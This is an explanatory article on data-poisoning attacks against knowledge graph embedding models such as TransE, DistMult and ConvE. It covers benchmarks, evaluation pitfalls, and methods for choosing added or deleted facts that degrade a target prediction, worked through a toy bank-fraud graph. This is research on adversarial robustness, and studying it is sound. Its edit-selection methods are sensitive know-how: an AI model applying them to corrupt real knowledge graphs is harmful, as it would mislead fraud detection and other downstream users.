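# Adversarial vulnerability of knowledge graph embedding models, and whether relation patterns predict it

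## How embedding models predict missing facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as a network. Its nodes are entities, such as people, films, drugs or word meanings, and each labelled arrow between two nodes records one fact about them. A fact is written (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object; some papers call it a triple and write (head, relation, tail). Search engines, recommender systems, banks and biomedical researchers use these graphs, but many facts are missing from them. Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, repeat an estimate that more than 66% of the person entries in Freebase and DBpedia, two large public graphs, lack a birthplace.

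A knowledge graph embedding model predicts missing facts by representing every entity and relation as a vector (a list of numbers) and computing from the vectors how plausible a given fact is. The model learns these vectors from the facts already in the graph, so anyone who can add or remove a few facts before training may be able to change its predictions. Bhardwaj (2022) points out in *Adversarial Robustness of Representation Learning for Knowledge Graphs* that outsiders often have this chance, because many operators build their graphs automatically from web text or user contributions. Some research on this weakness draws on logical regularities between relations, such as the fact that "owns" and "is owned by" describe the same link in opposite directions. Whether such regularities can tell us which predictions an attacker can change depends on how the models work.

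### A small graph

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns*, illustrate the problem with fraud detection at a bank. A slightly enlarged version of their graph has five entities: three people, Karl, Bob and Joe, and two bank accounts, Account42 and Account17. Joe is a mobster and Bob is above suspicion. The relations are owns, is_owned_by and affiliated_with, and the graph holds four facts:

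- (Karl, owns, Account42)
- (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl)
- (Bob, owns, Account17)
- (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl)

With five possible subjects, three relations and five possible objects, the graph could contain 75 facts, and 71 of them are absent. Of these, (Account17, is_owned_by, Bob) must be true given what the words mean, and (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) very probably is. Others, such as (Account42, owns, Joe), are nonsense. The graph does not show which absent facts are true, and under the open-world assumption a missing fact is unknown rather than false.

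Link prediction is the task of finding which of the facts missing from a knowledge graph are true. It usually takes the form of a query with one blank, such as (Karl, affiliated_with, ?). In this example, the bank needs the model to answer Joe, but Karl would much prefer that it answer Bob.

### From vectors to scores

A scoring function combines the vectors of a subject, a relation and an object into one number, and a higher number means a more plausible fact. Models differ mainly in their scoring function. *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, the oldest of the five models that matter most here. *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (Yang, Yih and colleagues, 2014) introduced DistMult, and *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon and colleagues, 2016)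 introduced ComplEx. Dettmers and colleagues developed ConvE, and Sun, Deng and colleagues introduced RotatE in *RotatE* (2019).

In the formulas below, **s**, **r** and **o** are the three vectors, and sᵢ, rᵢ and oᵢ are their i-th entries.

| Model | Score of (s, r, o) | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| TransE | −‖**s** + **r** − **o**‖ | It treats the relation as a step from the subject and measures how far that step lands from the object. |
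| DistMult | Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ oᵢ | It multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. |
| ComplEx | Re(Σᵢ sᵢ rᵢ ōᵢ) | It does the same with complex numbers, reversing the sign of the object's imaginary parts (the bar) and keeping the real part of the sum (Re), so that subject and object play different roles. |
| ConvE | f(vec(f([**s**; **r**] ∗ ω)) W) · **o** | It reshapes subject and relation into small grids, slides filters ω over them as an image classifier would, flattens the result (vec), projects it with a matrix W, and compares it with the object; f is a simple nonlinear function. |
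| RotatE | −‖**s** ∘ **r** − **o**‖, every rᵢ of length 1 | It treats the relation as a rotation of each complex entry of the subject (∘ is entry-by-entry multiplication) and measures the distance to the object. |

Real models use vectors with about 20 to 1,000 entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose Karl is (1, 2), affiliated_with is (2, −1), Joe is (3, 2) and Bob is (0, 5). TransE adds the relation to Karl to get (3, 1). This differs from Joe by (0, −1), a distance of 1, and from Bob by (3, −4), a distance of 5. So (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) scores −1 and (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) scores −5.

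DistMult would learn different vectors from the same graph, but with these numbers it gives Joe a score of (1 × 2 × 3) + (2 × −1 × 2) = 2 and Bob a score of (1 × 2 × 0) + (2 × −1 × 5) = −10. Both models rank Joe above Bob. Comparing the sizes of scores between models is meaningless, and comparing them between queries within one model isn't very meaningful either, because each relation has its own spread of scores. The order of the candidates for a single query is what matters.

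The scoring function also determines which relation patterns a model can express. For example, swapping Karl and Joe leaves DistMult's score at 2 but lowers TransE's from −1 to about −4.1.

### Training against false alternatives

A knowledge graph contains only facts asserted as true, and a model trained on these alone could do well in training by scoring every fact as plausible. Training therefore generates false facts by replacing the subject or object of a true one with another entity. For example, (Karl, owns, Account42) yields (Karl, owns, Joe) or (Bob, owns, Account42). This method assumes that the graph is complete in the immediate neighbourhood of each fact, which is sometimes wrong. If Karl and Bob share the account, (Bob, owns, Account42) is true, but the model still learns to reject it. According to Bhardwaj, implementers often do not check whether a generated fact is already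 in the graph, because most graphs are so sparse that a match is unlikely.

The model then adjusts its vectors until true facts outscore their false alternatives. For each pair of one true and one false fact, Yang and colleagues minimise

loss = max(0, 1 + score of the false fact − score of the true fact).

If Joe is the true answer in the earlier TransE example, the loss is max(0, 1 − 5 + 1) = 0, so training on this pair does not change the vectors. If Bob had scored −1.5, the loss would be 0.5, and the next training step would adjust the vectors to raise Joe's score and lower Bob's. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore stop affecting training.

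Bordes and colleagues use the same loss, but with an adjustable margin instead of 1. They start with random vectors. In each round, they rescale every entity vector to length 1, draw a batch of facts, make one false alternative for each, and adjust the vectors slightly to reduce the loss. Without the rescaling, which the toy example leaves out, the model could reduce the loss just by making its vectors longer.

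Later models changed this recipe. ConvE scores a subject and relation against every entity in the graph at once and treats each as a yes-or-no classification. For RotatE, Sun and colleagues observed that randomly drawn alternatives soon become too obviously false to teach anything. They weight each alternative by how plausible the current model finds it, and minimise

−log σ(γ − d) − Σᵢ pᵢ log σ(dᵢ − γ).

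Here d is the distance for the true fact and dᵢ is the distance for the i-th false one. γ is a fixed margin, pᵢ is the weight, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Training choices can matter about as much as the scoring function. When Yang and colleagues retrained TransE with a different optimisation method, it ranked the right answer in the top ten for 53.9% of queries on Freebase data, up from the published 47.1%. Comparing a model before and after an edit to its graph is therefore informative only if everything else about the training stays the same.

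### How an edit reaches a prediction it does not mention

TransE gives each entity one vector and uses it whether the entity is the subject or the object of a fact. DistMult, ComplEx and the other models here do the same. Karl's vector therefore has to fit every fact about Karl at once, which in the small graph means three of the four facts. Training places the vector where it fits those three best.

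Suppose we add the false fact (Bob, owns, Account42), which mentions neither Karl nor Joe and has nothing to do with affiliation. TransE was already trained to place Karl + owns near Account42, and retraining must now place Bob + owns there too. Because the owns vector is the same in both sums, the easiest way to fit both facts is to bring Karl and Bob close together. If retraining moves Karl from (1, 2) to (−1, 5), near Bob at (0, 5), and leaves the other vectors unchanged, Karl + affiliated_with becomes (1, 4). That point is about 1.4 from Bob and 2.8 from Joe, so Bob now ranks above Joe as the answer to (Karl, affiliated_with, ?).

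Real retraining moves all the vectors together, and adding a single fact will often have much less effect than this. The effect depends partly on how many other facts constrain Karl's vector. Still, any facts that share a vector can affect each other this way. This includes facts with the same relation, since every *owns* fact in the graph shapes the single vector for *owns*. In ConvE, all facts also share the filters ω and the matrix W. *Mind The Margins* (Memariani, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists this sharing, the graph's connectivity and the model's biases as reasons why a trained model represents some of its training facts much more strongly than others.

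### Ranking, MRR and Hits@k

To measure how well a model predicts, researchers hold back some true facts as a test set, and usually others as a validation set for tuning. For each test fact, they replace the object with every entity in the graph in turn and score each result. The rank of the correct object is 1 plus the number of candidates that score higher. They then do the same with the subject, so each test fact yields two queries.

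A query can have many right answers, though. Dettmers and colleagues mention that some graphs list more than 10,000 people as born in the United States. If the test fact is about one of them, thousands of other correct answers may rank higher. Bordes and colleagues proposed the filtered setting, now standard, which removes every candidate that forms a known fact in the training, validation or test set, except the test fact itself, before computing the rank.

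Two numbers usually summarise the ranks. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of one divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of queries whose correct answer ranks in the top k. Suppose the small example sits inside a bank's full graph, with thousands of customers, and consider three queries:

| Query | Correct answer | Candidates scoring higher | Of these, known facts | Unfiltered rank | Filtered rank |
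|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, affiliated_with, ?) | Joe | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (?, affiliated_with, Joe) | Karl | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| (Account17, is_owned_by, ?) | Bob | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The filtered MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3, or about 0.53, and without the filter it would be 0.45. Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3, and Hits@10 is 1.

MRR is much more sensitive to changes near the top of the list than to changes further down. If Joe slips from first place to second, the MRR falls from 0.53 to 0.37. If Bob instead slips from tenth place to thousandth, it falls only to 0.50. An attack that pushes a correct answer out of first place therefore lowers the MRR sharply, while one that worsens an already poor prediction barely changes it. The plain average of the ranks has the opposite fault, since a few very bad ranks can dominate it.

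A rank also only compares candidates with each other, so a candidate can rank first even when the model scores all of them as implausible. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that embedding models don't estimate their own uncertainty, so researchers in this literature use rank as a proxy for confidence.

### The benchmarks

Most experiments use a handful of small graphs. Density here means twice the number of facts divided by the number of entities, which is the average number of times an entity appears in a fact. The densities of five of the graphs come from Memariani and colleagues, who use this measure, and the same formula gives the densities of WN18 and FB15k.

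| Benchmark | Entities | Relations | Training facts | Validation facts | Test facts | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18 | 40,943 | 18 | 141,442 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.4 |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 86,835 | 3,034 | 3,134 | 4.5 |
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 483,142 | 50,000 | 59,071 | 79.2 |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 272,115 | 17,535 | 20,466 | 42.7 |
| UMLS | 135 | 46 | 5,216 | 652 | 661 | 96.7 |
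| KINSHIP | 104 | 25 | 8,544 | 1,068 | 1,074 | 205.5 |
| NELL-995 (h100 version) | 22,411 | 43 | 50,314 | 3,763 | 3,746 | 5.2 |

WN18 and WN18RR come from WordNet, a dictionary-like database in which specialists linked word senses by relations such as hypernym (the more general term) and hyponym (the more specific one). FB15k and FB15k-237 come from Freebase, an encyclopedic graph that volunteers built online, and contain a lot about films, actors, awards and sport. UMLS covers biomedical concepts. KINSHIP records family relations among the Alyawarra, an Aboriginal people of central Australia, and NELL-995 holds facts that a program extracted. Bhardwaj's attack experiments use slightly fewer entities for two of these graphs, 40,559 in WN18RR and 14,505 in FB15k-237, but the same training facts.

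WN18RR and FB15k-237 were created because the datasets they derive from, WN18 and FB15k, were too easy. In 2015, Toutanova and Chen's *Observed versus latent features for knowledge base and text inference* showed that a simple model using features directly visible in the graph did surprisingly well on both older datasets. It could do so because inverse relations leaked test answers into the training set. If the test set contains (feline, hyponym, cat) and the training set contains (cat, hypernym, feline), a model can find the answer by learning that the two relations are inverses. Bordes and colleagues had removed some inverse relations when they made FB15k, but many remained. Dettmers and colleagues reported leakage of 94% for WN18 and 81% for FB15k.

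To find out how much this mattered, they wrote a program that only exploits inverses. It searches the training facts for pairs of relations that nearly always occur in opposite directions between the same entities. For each test query, it checks whether the reversed fact is present. If so, it ranks that answer first, and otherwise it picks a rank at random. On WN18, the program reached an MRR of 0.963, ahead of ConvE's 0.943. On FB15k, it scored 0.660 to ConvE's 0.657, although its average rank was 2,501 to ConvE's 51 because it guessed at random on the remaining queries. A high score on either benchmark may therefore reflect little more than the ability to exploit inverse relations.

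Toutanova and Chen made FB15k-237 by keeping frequent relations and removing those that duplicated or inverted another, and Dettmers and colleagues later made WN18RR from WN18 the same way. On FB15k-237, the inverse program's MRR falls to 0.010, while ConvE scores 0.325 and ranks the right answer in the top ten about half the time.

WN18RR fixes the problem less thoroughly, because the procedure leaves in relations that are their own inverse, such as "similar to". The program still reaches 0.35 on it, not very far below ConvE's 0.43. Its Hits@1 and Hits@10 are also 0.35, as expected of a method that either finds the answer or guesses. So for roughly a third of the queries in WN18RR, the training set contains the answer with subject and object swapped. A finding that symmetry matters on this benchmark may partly reflect this overlap.

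The graphs also differ in how much evidence they contain about each entity. The average entity appears about 4 times in WN18RR's training facts and about 164 times in KINSHIP's. Deleting one fact about a typical entity therefore removes roughly a quarter of the model's direct evidence about it in WN18RR, but well under one percent in KINSHIP.

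## What counts as manipulating a prediction

A poisoning attack changes a model's predictions by changing the facts it learns from. As Zhang, Zheng and colleagues define it in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019), the attacker chooses a target fact that is absent from the training graph and may add or delete at most M facts. The goal is to make the target's score as low as possible after training on the edited graph, or as high as possible if the attacker wants the model to accept a false fact.

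Bhardwaj and colleagues test such attacks in four steps:

1. Train a clean model on the original graph.
2. Choose the target facts and work out the edits.
3. Make the edits and train a new model, the poisoned model, with the same settings.
4. Compare how the two models rank the targets.

To keep the settings the same, Bhardwaj and colleagues don't use early stopping, which ends training once results on the validation set stop improving and so could make one model train longer than the other.

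Let G be the training graph, E a set of edits, and m(G) any measure of how strongly a model trained on G predicts the target. The target's exposure at budget M is then

max [ m(G) − m(G with the edits E) ], over all allowed E of at most M edits.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly on a graph of realistic size. In FB15k-237, an attacker who wants to add a single fact with Karl as its subject can choose among 237 relations and about 14,500 objects, which makes about 3.4 million possible facts, and testing each one properly means retraining the model. Experiments therefore measure only the damage done by the best edits the researchers found. This is a lower bound on exposure, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe.

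The result also depends on which edits the researchers allow. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow only additions near the target's entities, and they forbid adding the decoy fact itself, which a real attacker could do. If Karl wants the model to answer Bob, the obvious edit is to add (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), but filtered ranking would then exclude Bob as a known answer, and Joe would still come first.

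Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters its input at test time, for example by changing a few pixels of an image. Link prediction offers little scope for evasion because the input is an entity and a relation from a fixed list. Poisoning also excludes tampering with the learned vectors. An attacker who could overwrite them could produce any prediction, and the attack would reveal nothing about how the model depends on its data.

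### Promoting and degrading, direct and indirect

An attacker can degrade a fact, lowering its rank among the candidates, or promote it, raising its rank. Because ranks are relative, promoting a decoy is also a way to degrade the target. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2019), in *Investigating Robustness and Interpretability of Link Prediction via Adversarial Modifications*, compared these two ways of degrading a target, using one added fact per target. On WN18, additions chosen to lower the targets' own scores cut DistMult's Hits@1 by 6.7 percentage points, while additions chosen to raise the score of the strongest false competitor cut it by 13.9. They explain the difference by arguing that a false fact's score is easier to change because nothing in the graph supports it yet.

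A direct edit changes a fact that contains one of the target's entities, and an indirect edit changes a fact that contains neither. In the earlier example, the false fact (Bob, owns, Account42) was an indirect attack on (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) through Karl's account. When Zhang and colleagues tried both kinds on WN18, deleting one well-chosen direct fact per target lowered TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.11, while deleting five indirect facts per target lowered it only to 0.35. They argue that an indirect edit's effect weakens along the way because each entity in between has other facts holding its vector in place. However, indirect edits are harder to find. Someone checking every fact about Karl and Joe would miss the false fact about Bob, and the number of facts to check grows exponentially with distance from the target.

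A targeted attack tries to change chosen predictions, while a non-targeted attack tries to lower the model's average accuracy. The difference shrinks as the list of targets grows. In one experiment, Pezeshkpour et al. targeted all 5,000 test facts of WN18, which comes close to attacking the model as a whole. Zhang et al. and Bhardwaj et al. also make the edits for all their targets at once and then retrain the model, so a prediction may change because of edits meant for other targets. For DistMult on WN18RR, Bhardwaj et al. had 1,315 targets with two decoys each, one for the subject and one for the object. Even one edit per decoy means as many as 2,630 false facts, or 3% of the training set.

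| | Targets | Allowed edits | Edits per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 random test facts | Additions or deletions, direct or indirect | 1 to 60 |
| Pezeshkpour and colleagues | All test facts, or 100 narrowly correct ones | Additions that share the target's object | 1 |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Test facts that the clean model ranks in its top 10 | Additions near the target's entities | 2 or 4 |

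### Score, rank and flip

An attack can count as successful if it lowers the target's score, worsens its rank, or causes a flip, which is a change in the top-ranked answer or in some other stated decision. Each of these can happen without at least one of the others.

In the earlier TransE example, Karl is (1, 2), affiliated_with is (2, −1), Joe is (3, 2) and Bob is (0, 5). The table gives the scores for (Karl, affiliated_with, ?) if retraining moves only one vector.

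| Change after retraining | Joe's score | Bob's score | Joe's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −5 | 1 |
| Karl moves to (1, 1) | −2 | −5.8 | 1 |
| Bob moves to (3, 1.5) | −1 | −0.5 | 2 |

Joe's score falls when Karl moves, but the bank still gets the same answer. The answer reverses when Bob moves, even though Joe's score doesn't change.

Every score can fall without changing any rank. If retraining made every DistMult vector 10% shorter, every score would shrink to 0.9³, or about 73%, of its old value. Joe's would drop from 2 to about 1.5, and every list of candidates would keep its order. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define their attack by the change in the target's score, which makes the best edit easier to find, but they judge the result by MRR and Hits@1.

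Whether a worse rank counts as a flip depends on how people use the list. Suppose the correct owner of an account slips from tenth place to fiftieth. A bank that looks only at the first name, which was already wrong, is unaffected, but a bank that investigates the first ten names now misses the owner.

### What a fall in MRR leaves open

Most attack studies report the MRR over all their targets. This average doesn't show how many predictions an attack changed, or whether a particular one survived. Suppose a model ranks the correct answer first for 100 queries, and an attack lowers its MRR from 1.00 to 0.90. The attack could have pushed 20 correct answers to second place, or 10 to around the thousandth while leaving the other 90 in first.

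Perhaps no correct answer lost first place. If all 100 had started in second place and slipped to third, the MRR would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.33, a drop of one third, while Hits@1 stayed at zero. Some targets may also improve while others get worse. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran Pezeshkpour and colleagues' attack against DistMult on FB15k-237, it lowered the MRR from 0.61 to 0.54 but raised Hits@1 from 0.38 to 0.41.

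### How much predictions change without an attacker

Training involves random choices: the starting vectors, the order of the facts, the false alternatives and, in many models, dropout, which switches off random parts of the model at each step. A number called the seed determines these choices. The same model trained on the same graph with a different seed gives somewhat different predictions.

Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, trained seven models on three graphs, using five seeds each, and measured how much the runs differed. In most cases the MRR hardly varied. On WN18RR, for example, the standard deviation was 0.001 for DistMult, 0.002 for TransE and 0.003 for ConvE. Yet for most combinations of model and graph, two runs disagreed on the top-ranked answer to about 40% of the queries. Two runs of RotatE on FB15k-237 shared, on average, only 4.3 of their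 top ten answers. TransE was much steadier, with two runs giving the same top answer at least 80% of the time.

Changing any one source of randomness had about as much effect as changing all of them. Switching to a different graphics processor while keeping every seed fixed also had about as much effect.

These figures overstate the noise in the predictions that attackers usually care about, because they cover every test query, including those where the model has no good answer and several poor candidates are nearly tied. When a query has several right answers, two runs may also rank different ones first. *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) measures only whether the correct answer is in the top ten. It compares a baseline model with ten others that differ from it only in their seed and match its Hits@10 to within one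 percentage point. The table shows how many test queries had their correct answer move into or out of the top ten, either in at least one of the ten reruns or in the rerun that differed most from the baseline.

| Model | WN18RR, any rerun | WN18RR, worst rerun | FB15k-237, any rerun | FB15k-237, worst rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 7.6% | 3.4% | 38.5% | 14.5% |
| DistMult | 16.9% | 6.8% | 32.0% | 12.0% |
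| ComplEx | 21.7% | 8.5% | 30.8% | 11.6% |
| ConvE | 22.2% | 8.8% | 34.0% | 13.0% |
| RotatE | 19.5% | 7.4% | 16.3% | 6.4% |

TransE is the least stable of these models on FB15k-237, although Méroué and colleagues found it the most stable on the same graph. The two teams measured different things and tuned their models differently, so I wouldn't call TransE stable or unstable in general.

Predictions conflicted less on WN18 and FB15k than on the versions without inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that relation patterns are part of the reason, and we would expect fewer conflicts if a learned pattern determines the answer. But there is a simpler explanation in their proof that two models of nearly equal accuracy can disagree on at most 2(1 − Hits@10) of the queries, plus the tolerance. At a Hits@10 of 95%, that limit is 11% of queries. At 50%, there is no limit, because the two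 models could each be right about a different half. Models are far more accurate on WN18 and FB15k, so the limit on disagreement is lower there, whatever the reason for their accuracy.

Retraining noise is therefore small for averages and large for single predictions. Chance is unlikely to explain a 0.05 drop in MRR after an attack, but it may well explain why one answer flips after one edit and one retraining. Using the same seed for both models doesn't solve this, since an extra fact changes the order of the training data and the random draws that follow.

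A better test is to retrain the model many times on both the original and the edited graph. If the answer flips in 8 of 10 runs with the edit and in 3 of 10 without it, the edit has raised the chance of a flip by about 50 percentage points, though ten runs give only a rough estimate.

### Random edits as a baseline

Adding false facts may do some harm wherever they go, so researchers also compare their attacks with random edits. Bhardwaj and colleagues added random facts near the target's entities, and in a separate test added them anywhere in the graph. These are the results for their targets on WN18RR:

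| Model | MRR, clean | MRR, random edits anywhere | MRR, random edits near target | Hits@1, clean | Hits@1, random edits near target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Random edits near the target lower the MRR by 2% for ConvE, 4% for DistMult, 6% for ComplEx and 20% for TransE. An attack that lowers the MRR by 20% therefore does no more damage than random edits on TransE, but ten times as much on ConvE.

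TransE's decline does not show that it is ten times as easy to manipulate as ConvE, because TransE initially ranked the correct answer first for only 3% of these queries and so had almost no correct top answers to lose. Nearly all of its decline happened further down the list. Its Hits@1 fell by 2 percentage points, the same as DistMult's and less than ComplEx's. On FB15k-237, where TransE started with a Hits@1 of 0.48, random edits near the target lowered its MRR by only 4%, compared with 8% for ConvE and 12% for ComplEx.

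Random edits can also reveal how noisy an experiment is. In the WN18 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, deleting random indirect facts raised TransE's MRR from 0.39 to 0.44. Their deliberate indirect deletions lowered it to 0.35, which is weak evidence that the attack works because the random deletions changed the MRR more. Their direct deletions are much more convincing. One deletion per target lowered the MRR of RESCAL, a relative of DistMult that represents each relation with a full matrix, from 0.41 to 0.02, while a random deletion lowered it only to 0.40. WN18 contains inverse relations, so the deleted fact may often have been the target in reverse, but Zhang and colleagues don't report which facts they deleted.

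### How the choice of targets affects the result

Bhardwaj and colleagues attack only test facts that the clean model ranks in its top ten. This makes sense, because an attacker has no reason to degrade a prediction that the model doesn't make. But the ranks of these facts are likely to decline somewhat when the model is retrained, even if nobody edits the training data. Some facts reach the top ten partly by luck in the clean run, and a new run will not repeat that luck. Facts that were unlucky in the clean run could offset this decline, but they aren't among the targets.

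Selecting targets by their rank in the clean run may explain part of an odd result on FB15k-237. Random edits near the targets lowered ComplEx's MRR from 0.61 to 0.54, and random edits anywhere in the graph lowered it almost as far, to 0.55. Either thousands of false facts do widespread harm, or much of the decline comes from how the targets were selected. Retraining on the unedited graph with new seeds would distinguish these explanations, but Bhardwaj and colleagues don't include that test. They also give a single value for each attack, without the spread over several runs.

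Pezeshkpour and colleagues show how much the choice of target facts can matter. They attacked all test facts and also a group of 100 that the model ranked first by the narrowest lead over the best false answer. Hits@1 for this group starts at 100%, so it can only fall. On YAGO3-10, a graph of about 123,000 entities drawn largely from Wikipedia, random additions lowered DistMult's Hits@1 by 2.1 percentage points over all test facts and by 12.4 points in the narrow-lead group. Their strongest attack lowered it by 10.1 and 50.7 points, respectively. Someone could quote either the loss over all test facts or the loss in the narrow-lead group as the effect of one false fact per target on DistMult.

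Choosing targets by rank also gives each model a different set of targets. On FB15k-237, Bhardwaj and colleagues attacked 3,342 facts for DistMult, 3,930 for ComplEx and 4,711 for ConvE. ConvE's additional facts may be harder ones that DistMult never ranked highly, and they may be easier to dislodge. A difference in results between two models may then come from the facts attacked rather than the models themselves. To compare models fairly, researchers could attack only the facts that every model ranks first and count how many each model loses, over several seeds.

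## The influence of a single fact, and how it is estimated without retraining

An attacker who can make only one or two edits has to find the facts that a prediction depends on most. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define the influence of a training fact as the drop in the target's score when the model trains without it:

influence = (target's score after training on G) − (target's score after training on G without the fact).

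For a false fact, the second term is the target's score after training on G with that fact added. In both cases, a large positive value means the edit would substantially lower the target's score.

Measuring influence this way requires retraining the model once per candidate. Memariani and colleagues call this the direct method but say it does not scale. It may be practical for deletions in a sparse graph such as WN18RR, but not for additions. In YAGO3-10, an attacker who fixes only the object of the false fact can choose from about 4.5 million candidates. At one minute per retraining, testing them all for a single target would take more than eight years.

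Attackers of other kinds of model often avoid such a search by calculating how a small change to the input would change the prediction. Bhardwaj explains that this is difficult with embedding models because they look up each entity's vector in a table, so there is no smooth function from the graph to the vectors to differentiate. Researchers instead estimate the influence of each candidate separately, using the vectors of the clean model. The methods below all assume that the attacker can read those vectors.

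### Shifting one entity's vector

Zhang and colleagues start with the vector that the attacker wants retraining to produce. They try to shift an entity's vector rather than a relation's, because a relation usually appears in many more facts, all of which constrain its vector.

1. Find the direction in which the target's score falls fastest as the subject's vector **s** moves, and take a small step that way. With f for the score of the target and ε for the step size, the desired shift is **d** = −ε · ∂f/∂**s**.
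2. For every candidate fact (s, r', o') about the same subject, compare its score before and after the shift:
   - benefit of deleting it = f(**s**, **r'**, **o'**) − λ₁ f(**s** + **d**, **r'**, **o'**)
   - benefit of adding it = λ₂ f(**s** + **d**, **r'**, **o'**) − λ₃ f(**s**, **r'**, **o'**)
3. Make the M edits with the highest benefit.

The λs are weights that the attacker sets. A training fact is worth deleting if it fits the subject's present vector well and the shifted one badly, because it helps hold the vector where it is. A false fact is worth adding if it fits the shifted vector better than the present one, because training on it will pull the vector toward the shifted position. For additions, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring only a random sample of the candidates.

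In the earlier DistMult example, Karl is (1, 2), affiliated_with is (2, −1) and Joe is (3, 2), so (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) scores 2. The derivative of the score with respect to Karl is the entry-by-entry product of affiliated_with and Joe, which is (6, −2). With a step size of 0.1, the desired shift is (−0.6, 0.2), which would move Karl to (0.4, 2.2) and lower the target's score to −2.

Suppose the graph also contains (Karl, owns, Account42), whose relation and object multiply to (3, 1), and (Karl, lives_in, Dublin), whose relation and object multiply to (−1, 3). With λ₁ = 1, the benefits of deleting them are:

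| Fact | Score now | Score after the shift | Benefit of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Karl, owns, Account42) | 5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| (Karl, lives_in, Dublin) | 5 | 6.2 | −1.2 |

The model scores both facts as equally plausible, but the attacker should delete only the first, because the second already pulls Karl's vector in the direction the attacker wants.

For DistMult with λ₁ = 1, this benefit is the step size times the dot product of (6, −2) with (3, 1) or (−1, 3). It measures whether two facts push Karl's vector in the same direction, but not how strongly Karl's other facts constrain that vector, so it is the same whether Karl appears in three facts or three hundred.

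For an indirect attack, Zhang and colleagues first compute the shift they want for the target, Karl, then look for the shift of a neighbouring entity, such as Account42, that would best fit the shifted Karl. They score edits to the facts about Account42 as before, but subtract a penalty that grows with the number of facts about the entities along the path. In their experiments, the neighbour was always one step away from the target.

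The next table gives the MRR of their 100 random targets after chosen edits and after the same number of random ones.

| Graph and edits | Edits per target | TransE, random | TransE, chosen | RESCAL, random | RESCAL, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18, no edits | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| WN18, direct deletions | 1 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| WN18, direct additions | 6 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
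| WN18, indirect deletions | 5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| WN18, indirect additions | 20 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| FB15k, no edits | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| FB15k, direct deletions | 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| FB15k, direct additions | 8 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| FB15k, indirect deletions | 20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| FB15k, indirect additions | 60 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

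Deleting facts did more damage than adding them, even with far fewer edits. On FB15k, eight chosen additions per target lowered TransE's MRR no further than eight random ones, while four chosen deletions lowered it from 0.26 to 0.19. Indirect edits lowered the MRR by only 0.02 to 0.07. Additional edits also had less and less effect, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the most valuable candidates being used up first.

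The method is fast, taking 0.13 seconds per target on a laptop to choose direct deletions and 14 seconds to choose indirect additions. It can also explain predictions. *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* (2025) treats the facts the method selects for deletion as the ones the model needed to infer the target.

### Estimating where retraining would move the vector

CRIAGE (Completion Robustness and Interpretability via Adversarial Graph Edits), the method of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, accounts for how strongly other facts constrain a vector. It considers only edits of the form (s', r', o), which share the target's object, and assumes that such an edit changes only the object's vector. Any effect on the target's subject and relation should be secondary, and calculating it would take too much computation.

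CRIAGE works for models whose score is a dot product **z** · **o**, where **z** combines the subject and relation. In DistMult, **z** is their entry-by-entry product. Let **z'** be the same combination for the added fact, and let φ = σ(**z'** · **o**) be the probability that the clean model assigns to that fact. The estimate takes four steps.

1. If only **o** moves, the target's score changes by **z** · (new **o** − old **o**).
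2. When training has finished, the pulls of all the training facts and their false alternatives on **o** cancel out. The added fact upsets this balance with a new pull, (1 − φ)**z'**, which is stronger the less plausible the model finds the fact.
3. As **o** moves, the other facts pull it back. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to **o**, describes how quickly this resistance grows. A first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the growth as a straight line, puts the new balance where (H + φ(1 − φ)**z'z'**ᵀ)(new **o** − old **o**) = (1 − φ)**z'**.
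4. Solving for the new **o** gives

change in the target's score ≈ (1 − φ) **z** · (H + φ(1 − φ)**z'z'**ᵀ)⁻¹ **z'**.

For a deletion, Pezeshkpour and colleagues use the same expression with a minus sign.

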